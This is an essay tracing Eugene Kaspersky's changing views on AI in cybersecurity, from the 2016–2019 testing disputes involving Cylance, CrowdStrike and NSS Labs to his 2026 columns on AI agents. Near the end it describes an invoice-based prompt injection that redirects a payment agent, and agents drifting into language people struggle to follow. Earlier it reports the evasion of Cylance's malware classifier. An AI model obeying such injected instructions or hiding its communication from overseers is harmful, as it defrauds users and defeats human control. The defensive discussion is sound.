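Cylance preferred to run its own demonstrations, which led to a public quarrel with Sophos, a British antivirus company. Sophos accused Cylance of switching off default protection in Sophos's product to make its own look better, according to iTnews' *Sophos and Cylance in public fight over cheating*. Sophos then posted a comparison video, which Cylance called rigged. In *Thoughts on comparative testing* (2016), Sophos maintained that it had used default and recommended settings, and that it took the video down only because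 Cylance had frightened the reseller who supplied the software. Both accounts come from companies involved in the dispute, so neither is neutral.

Cylance advised buyers to test its product themselves. In April 2017 Ars Technica reported on a customer who had done so with 48 files that Cylance supplied as malware samples. Cylance's product flagged all 48 and its competitors' products flagged fewer, but seven of the files were harmless. Cylance said that it disguises known malware to make it look new, which sometimes breaks the malware.

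The product flagged 48 files, including all seven harmless ones. SecurityWeek's *Cylance Battles Malware Testing Industry* calls this a false positive rate of just over 14.5%, but that figure is the share of alarms that were false (7 ÷ 48). The false positive rate, which is the share of harmless files flagged, was 100%. Neither number measures how the product did in normal use, because Cylance had chosen the files. The result illustrates why a buyer should not let the vendor pick the samples. Vikram Phatak, the chief executive of the testing company NSS Labs, nonetheless defended Cylance's approach and faulted only how it was carried out.

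By then, NSS Labs had started a larger dispute by publishing results for 13 products on 14 February 2017. Its announcement, *9 Vendors Received Recommended Rating* (2017), gave effectiveness scores from 57.9% to 100%. CrowdStrike came 12th and Cylance third, according to the Orange County Business Journal's *CrowdStrike's Effort to Block Industry Report Fails*. Cylance issued a press release about its rating, less than three months after Permeh dismissed the testers' metrics as meaningless.

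CrowdStrike had tried to stop the report. It had hired NSS Labs for private tests in 2016 but refused to take part in a public one, and it objected that NSS Labs had then obtained the software through a reseller. On 10 February it sued. CrowdStrike wanted to bar NSS Labs from using its software in any public test and from publishing anything about the company, according to the US District Court for the District of Delaware's opinion in *CrowdStrike, Inc. v. NSS Labs, Inc*. The judge denied the request on 13 February, the law firm Richards, Layton & Finger (2017) reported, and the results came out the next day.

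In a May 2019 settlement, NSS Labs withdrew its CrowdStrike test results and apologised. It admitted that the testing was incomplete and that it had not properly switched on the product's prevention features, according to Dark Reading's *NSS Labs Admits Its Test of CrowdStrike Falcon Was 'Inaccurate'* (2019).

NSS Labs sued CrowdStrike, Symantec, ESET and AMTSO in September 2018, alleging that they had conspired to keep it from testing their products. TechTarget's *NSS Labs drops antitrust suit against AMTSO, Symantec and ESET* reports that a judge dismissed the antitrust claims in August 2019 but allowed them to be amended, and that NSS Labs dropped the case that December. By then NSS Labs had begun hiding the names of vendors that scored badly, though buyers especially need that information.

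Kaspersky Lab also complained about the February 2017 test. In *New test methodology*, posted on 22 February, the company said that its product had done quite well but that its own repeat of the tests had given very different results. *Actual case of indecorous test*, a later post, says that NSS Labs declined to hand over some of the malware and used Kaspersky Lab databases more than a month old in most of the tests. It also says that NSS Labs counted PsExec, a legitimate Microsoft tool for administrators, as malicious.

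Kaspersky Lab's complaints were specific, and it said NSS Labs had accepted some of them. The complaint about old databases is weaker than it looks, because testing a product after a month without updates is a fair way to check whether it can recognise new malware by itself, as the next-gen vendors said theirs could. Kaspersky Lab also objected that NSS Labs had marked it down for missing a malware sample that shut itself down when it detected the security product. SentinelOne had made nearly the same objection to tests that it thought favoured companies like Kaspersky Lab.

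In August 2019 CERT/CC, a US centre that publishes warnings about software flaws, reported that attackers could make simple changes to most known malicious files so that Cylance's model would classify them as harmless. Security researchers had found the method, and the warning applied to versions from before 21 July 2019. Kaspersky had predicted in 2016 that someone who studied such a model would find a way around it.

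### What became of the companies

Kaspersky had predicted that the bubble would burst, leaving investors and customers disillusioned with AI security. NSS Labs counted more than $1.8 billion of investment in next-generation endpoint companies between 2014 and early 2017, in a market of more than 60 vendors. His talk of "billions" was therefore less exaggerated than it seemed from the funding of the three best-known companies.

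Cylance's history fits Kaspersky's forecast best. BlackBerry bought the company in February 2019 for $1.4 billion in cash, well above the valuation of at least $1 billion that it had received from investors in 2016. Six years later, BlackBerry sold the business to the security company Arctic Wolf for $160 million in cash, about 11% of what it had paid, plus about 5.5 million Arctic Wolf shares. Cylance's backers had sold at a high price and BlackBerry took the loss, much as Kaspersky had described, although this does not show that the backers had planned it.

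CrowdStrike's history fits Kaspersky's criticism worst. Business Insider's *$667 million startup Crowdstrike just lost an ugly public spat* put the company's value at $667 million in 2017, and its stock-market value passed $100 billion in 2025. According to CrowdStrike, the research firm IDC ranked it first by revenue in modern endpoint security for 2020. CrowdStrike did not make an annual profit until the year to January 2024, when it earned $89 million, and it lost $19 million the year after.

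Kaspersky's remark that no significant AI security company had made a profit stayed roughly true for years. SentinelOne still lost $288 million in the year to January 2025, though Darktrace, a British company that sold AI for spotting unusual activity on networks, made a profit of $59 million in the year to June 2023. Investors did not lose interest, and the investment firm Thoma Bravo bought Darktrace for about $5.3 billion in 2024. Customers did not come to reject machine learning as a fraud either.

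The US government restricted Kaspersky Lab's products from 2017 and banned new sales in 2024, as the security writer Bruce Schneier noted in *The US Is Banning Kaspersky* (2024). The company's market losses are therefore poor evidence on this dispute.

### Outside assessments in 2021 and 2026

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, had less at stake because it did not sell security products. Its report *Machine Learning and Cybersecurity: Hype and Reality*, quoted by Schneier (2021) in *The Future of Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, concluded that machine learning could help defenders detect attacks and decide which to deal with first. In many cases, though, it elaborated on older methods and gave attackers something new to attack. CSET expected gradual improvements and no transformation of the industry "barring additional breakthroughs".

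CSET's conclusions are close to Kaspersky's view of the products, but without his claim that AI did not exist. Their condition about breakthroughs has since become important. CSET listed some forms of vulnerability discovery among the tasks that machine learning might automate, and by 2026 the leading AI companies were building models that could find unknown software flaws. The conclusions are therefore a better guide to the security products of the 2010s than to those of 2026.

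In September 2026 Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped the WannaCry ransomware worm in 2017, made a complaint much like Kaspersky's. Vendors were saying that AI let attackers move at "machine speed" and that only AI could stop them. In *Machine Speed is a lie*, published on his MalwareTech site, Hutchins replied that attacks had been automated for decades. In 2003, for example, the number of computers infected by the SQL Slammer worm doubled every 8.5 seconds. He added that security teams had used machine learning for more than ten years, and that "AI-native" companies implied that only they had automation.

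Some of Hutchins's evidence comes from CrowdStrike, now a large vendor that markets its own AI. It found that attackers in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to get from the first computer they entered to another one, or to gain greater privileges. Hutchins points out that this time was already falling before ChatGPT appeared. He also argues that a faster alarm may not help much. If a business needs 30 minutes to contain an intrusion, the average attacker will already have gained further access, even if an AI product raised the alarm within milliseconds. He recommends measures that need no AI, such as protecting stored passwords and automatically disconnecting a computer after a reliable alert.

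A critic on the blog flyingpenguin agreed with this advice but not with the evidence. In *Fighting AI Speed is Like Trying to Outswim Loch Ness Monster*, the critic objects that Hutchins trusts CrowdStrike's 29-minute figure but dismisses another from the same report, an 89% rise in attacks by people using AI. The critic also says that outsiders cannot check Hutchins's claim that such attacks were "extremely rare", which he based on his own access to criminals' systems. One case he left out was that of an amateur who had used commercial AI models to break into at least fourteen companies. This weakens his claim about attackers more than his advice, because a stolen password that no longer works is useless however fast the attacker is.

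## Kaspersky's views on AI from 2019 to 2026

Kaspersky kept attacking the word "AI" after the 2016 posts. In August 2019, while opening a centre in Cyberjaya, Malaysia, where customers can inspect Kaspersky Lab's source code, he called AI "a marketing bulls–t", the Philippine newspaper BusinessMirror reported. He gave an example from outside security, saying that drivers now relied on online maps and no longer kept the map in their heads. He added that "one day it [AI] will kill us" if people did not take care of their "immunity". The newspaper supplied the word in brackets, so he may not have meant AI. If he did, he was probably worried about people depending on machines, which can be dangerous whether or not the machines are intelligent.

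*Here's how we should approach artificial intelligence* probably dates from spring 2023, since it mentions a public debate on China's draft AI law and other plans from about that time. Kaspersky wrote that he was tired of AI news and expected journalists to tire of it too, though not for at least another year or two. He called it "a debatable matter" whether governments should regulate AI at all.

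He also now wrote about AI systems without putting "AI" in inverted commas. In September 2016 he had used the inverted commas and told readers that he did so because AI did not exist.

### "Currently impossible"

In 2025, Kaspersky still did not think anyone had built real AI. On 11 April, he complained in *AI-Apocalypse Now?* that people apply the term to almost any software that runs by itself. He called an encyclopedia's definition of AI "rather primitive" because it would cover a program that can only play chess. He now called his own standard "strong AI", or artificial general intelligence (AGI), and wrote that creating it was "currently impossible".

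His reasons were that existing systems had no common sense or consciousness, that humanity could not make enough of the necessary chips, and that nobody had the software or knew even in theory how strong AI would work. He added that generative AI, which produces text and images, might be a dead end. He concluded that neither his generation nor its children had anything to worry about.

These reasons are not very consistent with each other. If nobody knows how strong AI would work, Kaspersky could not know that the world was unable to make enough chips for it. Not knowing how it would work is also a poor basis for a forecast that covers his children's lifetimes.

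His complaint that AI programs were too narrow was also out of date. In 2016 he had dismissed a chatbot that passed the Turing test, in which a machine must convince people in conversation that it is human, because it could only imitate a 13-year-old. In 2025 he wrote that AI programs were "not even trying to be universal", but in the same post he listed mathematics, drawing, coding, poetry and chess among the things AI could already do.

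Kaspersky admitted that he was not an AI expert, "not even close", and put his questions to four colleagues. Vladimir Dashchenko, who works on the security of industrial systems, disagreed with him and thought AGI would arrive soon because the technology was advancing very quickly.

Vladislav Tushkanov, the head of the company's AI research centre, made no firm prediction. He said that progress was fast and that small models already outperformed the much larger ones of two years before, but that nobody knew how long this progress would continue with the transformer, the neural-network design behind current large language models (LLMs), which learn from huge amounts of text. He added that experts had not agreed on what true AI is or how to recognise it, and that he had often been wrong about what LLMs would be able to do. His answer is better than Kaspersky's because it allows for both fast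 progress and a dead end.

The other two agreed with Kaspersky on timing. Sergey Soldatov, who runs the company's security operations centre, thought strong AI was still far off. Igor Kuznetsov, the head of its global research team, thought LLMs were not much more than "an advanced parrot" that remixes material from the internet.

Kaspersky also asked whether AI could destroy humanity. Soldatov said that strong AI definitely would, and Tushkanov did not answer. Dashchenko joked that AI was already breeding people through dating apps. Kaspersky's summary lists himself and Kuznetsov as "no", though neither wrote quite that. Kuznetsov thought it could happen if people relied entirely on AI and stopped developing their own intelligence. Kaspersky gave odds of 50%, as a joke about not knowing, and added that even existing AI could do it, but only if somebody deliberately trained it to.

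He sounded much less relaxed 17 days later in an interview with the Indian news agency PTI, which The Week published as *Eugene Kaspersky sounds alarm on AI-driven cybercrime outpacing traditional defences urges rethink*. He said criminals were using AI "more and more" and professional hackers used it to develop sophisticated malicious code. Because faked voices and videos had become so good, he advised, "if someone calls you, don't trust anyone". Software can help criminals without having general intelligence, so these warnings are consistent with the April post. But readers he had just told to "stop stressing over AI" could easily have missed the distinction.

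### The company's AI marketing

Kaspersky Lab had meanwhile come to accept the "AI" label. Around the end of 2022, a writer on its official blog admitted having dismissed AI in cybersecurity as "vaporware" until very recently. The writer had taken "AI-powered" to be a vendor's elegant way of saying that it had no data and had made up a few heuristics instead. The forum user vtqhtr413 shared the post under the title *How AI solutions will change our lives*.

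In 2023 Kaspersky Lab presented a set of ethical principles at the Internet Governance Forum, an international meeting on internet policy. *Principles of ethical use of AI systems in cybersecurity* states that machine learning "can be considered a subset of AI". Eugene Kaspersky had written in June 2016 that calling machine learning AI was misleading.

In its principles, the company keeps more of his technical argument than of his vocabulary. It commits to multilayered protection and favours models in the cloud over models on customers' machines. It also promises "human control", meaning that specialists monitor how the systems perform and correct them if necessary, but do not check every verdict. Kaspersky Lab reported in 2024 that its AI Analyst, which filters out false alarms for customers' security teams, had closed more than 100,000 alerts in 2023 without human intervention.

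*How 20 years of AI expertise is shaping the future of cybersecurity* (Kaspersky Lab, August 2025) advertised AI in the company's own products while complaining about other vendors' campaigns for "next-gen" AI features. It warned that inexperienced vendors may train their models on too little data and miss threats. Kaspersky had made much the same argument in 2016.

Kaspersky Lab dates its first "AI/ML technology" to 2004, when it introduced Auto-Woodpecker, a program that analysed malicious code and was named after the company's human virus analysts, known as "woodpeckers". In April 2025 Kaspersky wrote that the company had used such technology for "almost 20 years". By August the figure was "over two decades".

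Ilya Markelov, who heads the company's unified platform, went further and said that all its products include AI. He explained that products without an AI assistant have KSN, the company's cloud system. By this standard, a product includes AI if it gets some of its verdicts from a server that runs machine learning. In 2016 Kaspersky criticized other companies for this sort of relabelling.

Eugene Kaspersky said he was proud that his company had been among the first to implement "this bright AI future". He asked how else it could have coped with almost half a million new malicious programs a day, nearly the same question he had answered with "machine learning" in 2016.

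Some of this reflects a change in common usage. By 2023 governments, journalists and customers were calling all kinds of machine learning AI, and a vendor that refused to use the word would have lost business. In the company's own 2024 survey, 94% of businesses considered AI-powered security crucial. Kaspersky could also say that he had kept his old standard but now applied it to the term "strong AI".

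But researchers had used "AI" in the broad sense since 1955, so the experts' usage had not changed. Kaspersky had also complained that the word made decades-old methods sound new, and a customer who reads in 2025 that a program from 2004 was AI could get the same wrong impression. Kaspersky Lab was at least more restrained than Cylance had been. The charge of inconsistency is fair against the company's marketing but weaker against Kaspersky's opinion of the technology, which hardly changed until 2026.

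### Second thoughts about agents

Kaspersky's views on AI continued to fluctuate in 2026. In May, the magazine Ekspert (2026) interviewed him under a headline that compared AI to electricity and predicted that it would be everywhere. On 18 June, according to RT's *Kaspersky: AI Will Not Take Control from Humans* (2026), he said that AI had no intelligence at all and was just a search system that could not come up with anything new, so it "categorically" could not seize control.

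His evidence was a problem he had made up and given to an AI, which found no answer because there was none on the internet. He said the company therefore still employed mathematicians with real intelligence. RT does not describe the problem or name the model, and one failure would not show that AI can never produce anything new. The conclusion about control does not follow either, because a program could take over a computer system with methods that somebody else invented, as ordinary malware does.

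By August he had also published a post titled *There are agents everywhere, Neo*. An AI agent is a model that carries out multi-step tasks by using software tools with some independence. Kaspersky wrote that in a few years AI had gone from "dim-witted but tireless talking parrots" to tools that solve problems requiring experience, knowledge and creativity. He now called it "a highly capable colleague". He blamed part of the excitement on companies hoping for trillion-dollar stock-market launches, but said the leap in quality was undeniable. He had been a techno-optimist all his life, but had started to doubt whether everything would stay under control.

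Kaspersky's description of AI as a creative colleague is hard to reconcile with his description of it as a search system that cannot think of anything new. He may have changed his mind over the summer, or he may have been simplifying for a general audience in June.

Kaspersky (2026) explained the change most fully in *How Eugene Kaspersky Assesses the Threats from AI Agents*, a column for the same magazine published on 23 November 2026. He described AI as above all algorithms and mathematical models, using the description he had given in 2016 to argue that AI did not exist to calm readers who expected something supernatural.

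He also withdrew his earlier claim that LLMs could pose no danger by themselves because an AI that cannot press the red button will not press it. "Alas," he now wrote, things had turned out to be more complicated. An agent receives a goal and works through a chain of actions with whatever tools people have connected to it. If they give it enough access and too few restrictions, the button may well get pressed. The old claim is still strictly true of a model with no access to the button, but people were now connecting models to buttons all the time.

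Kaspersky also admitted that one of his forecasts was wrong. In 2025 he had told an audience that AI-assisted attacks would grow over the next five years, and had drawn graphs. He now wrote that criminals had fulfilled this five-year plan in less than two years. He gave no numbers from the graphs, so readers cannot check how far off he was. In April 2025 he had already told PTI that criminals were using AI more and more, so the speed of the change probably surprised him more than the change itself.

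His explanation for the speed is economic. He calls AI "automation on steroids" that lets attackers win by numbers more than by skill, and says that defenders have to make attacks unprofitable because no system is invulnerable. An attack pays, on average, if

chance of success × gain > cost of the attack

A hypothetical attack that costs $10,000 and succeeds 5% of the time pays only if the victim is worth more than $200,000 to the attacker (10,000 ÷ 0.05). If AI cuts the cost to $1,000, the victim need only be worth more than $20,000, and there are many more of those. Earlier that month the company had published an analysis of an AI-automated attack on educational organisations in Latin America and Africa, according to CNews' *Kaspersky Lab Presents First Detailed Technical Analysis of a Real Attack on Organisations* (2026). Cheaper attacks might make targets such as schools profitable, though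 a single case cannot establish a trend.

Kaspersky also worried that people no longer always understand what agents are doing, and asked, "How do you control what you don't understand?" He described an experiment he had read about in the journal *Science*, in which researchers at the company Emergence AI let LLM agents talk to each other for a long time. The agents shortened their messages, dropped grammar and used odd metaphors that people found hard to follow, but still understood each other.

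He referred readers to his specialists' recent work on protection, probably the guide covered in CNews' *Kaspersky Lab Releases Guide to AI Agent Security Through the Lens of Cyber Immunity* (2026). "Cyber immunity" is the company's name for systems built from isolated parts, so that one compromised part cannot take over the rest. He recommended treating the LLM as untrusted and outside data as potentially malicious, forbidding everything not expressly permitted, and having a person confirm any action that cannot be undone.

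Suppose an agent reads and pays a company's invoices, and an attacker hides an instruction in one of them to send money to a new account. The model may well follow it. If a separate program makes the payments and accepts only approved accounts, the transfer still fails. This is sensible design, and it does not depend on the model's intelligence or honesty. Human confirmation is a weaker safeguard, for the reason Kaspersky had just given. A person who does not understand what an agent is doing cannot judge whether to approve it, and someone who has to approve hundreds of actions a day will probably stop reading them.

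Kaspersky did not say whether he still thought strong AI impossible for now. He rejected the Hollywood scenarios. He did not expect agents to destroy humanity, and he thought they probably would not replace it in the next few years. Nineteen months earlier, he had been confident about how AI would develop during his children's lifetimes, but now he was putting off finishing the slides for an upcoming talk because a month of AI news would make them out of date.

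### The 2016 criteria and AI at the end of 2026

The leading models of late 2026 meet several of the requirements that Kaspersky set for real AI in June 2016, when AI seemed far from meeting them.

Using large amounts of messy data in many formats is no longer difficult. Current models train on enormous, untidy collections of text, images, sound and computer code, and they work with all of these together.

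Language models can partly learn by themselves. They learn from raw text by predicting what comes next, so nobody has to label the examples, and they can improve further by practising on tasks that a computer can mark. But developers still choose the data and the tasks, and a released model's weights generally stay fixed until the developer trains it again. The model can use what it reads during a task or keep notes for later, which is a more limited kind of learning.

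Kaspersky also wanted a machine to adapt and make its own decisions in completely new situations. The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 comes close to testing this. It puts a model into small game-like environments without giving it the rules, so the model has to work out by experiment what its actions do and what counts as winning. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026) launched the benchmark in March with the paper *ARC-AGI-3*. At the time, people could solve every environment, while the best models scored below 1%.

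In November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize's results in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, where Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) gives Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 79%. Puzzles of this kind are much tidier than an unfamiliar workplace, and by November developers knew what sort of test to expect. Still, Kaspersky could no longer say that machines fail at any task they have not seen before.

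Kaspersky's strangest requirement was perhaps that AI pass intellectual advances on to its descendants, which is now common in the industry. AI writes most of the leading AI companies' code and does a growing share of their research, so today's models help to build their successors. Developers also train new models on the output of older ones. Models do not yet do this independently, because people still decide which models to build and what to keep from the old ones. However, humans also rely on schools and books to pass on knowledge, and Kaspersky never said how much help was allowed.

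Later events also undercut Kaspersky's joke about Nobel Prizes and his June claim that AI cannot come up with anything new. There is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, but in November 2026 mathematicians obtained a proof, produced with AI, of the Riemann hypothesis. This 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed was among the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics. No search system could have found the proof on the internet, because it was not there.

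Internal motivation is the requirement that remains unclear. An agent usually gets its goal from a person, although it can set itself intermediate goals. If "internal" means that nobody else supplied the goal, agents mostly fail the requirement, but people might too, since they did not choose to be hungry or curious. If it means that the machine wants something, no benchmark score can show whether it does, and Kaspersky did not propose a test. By his account in November, an agent can do serious harm without motives of its own if it has a goal, some tools and too much access.
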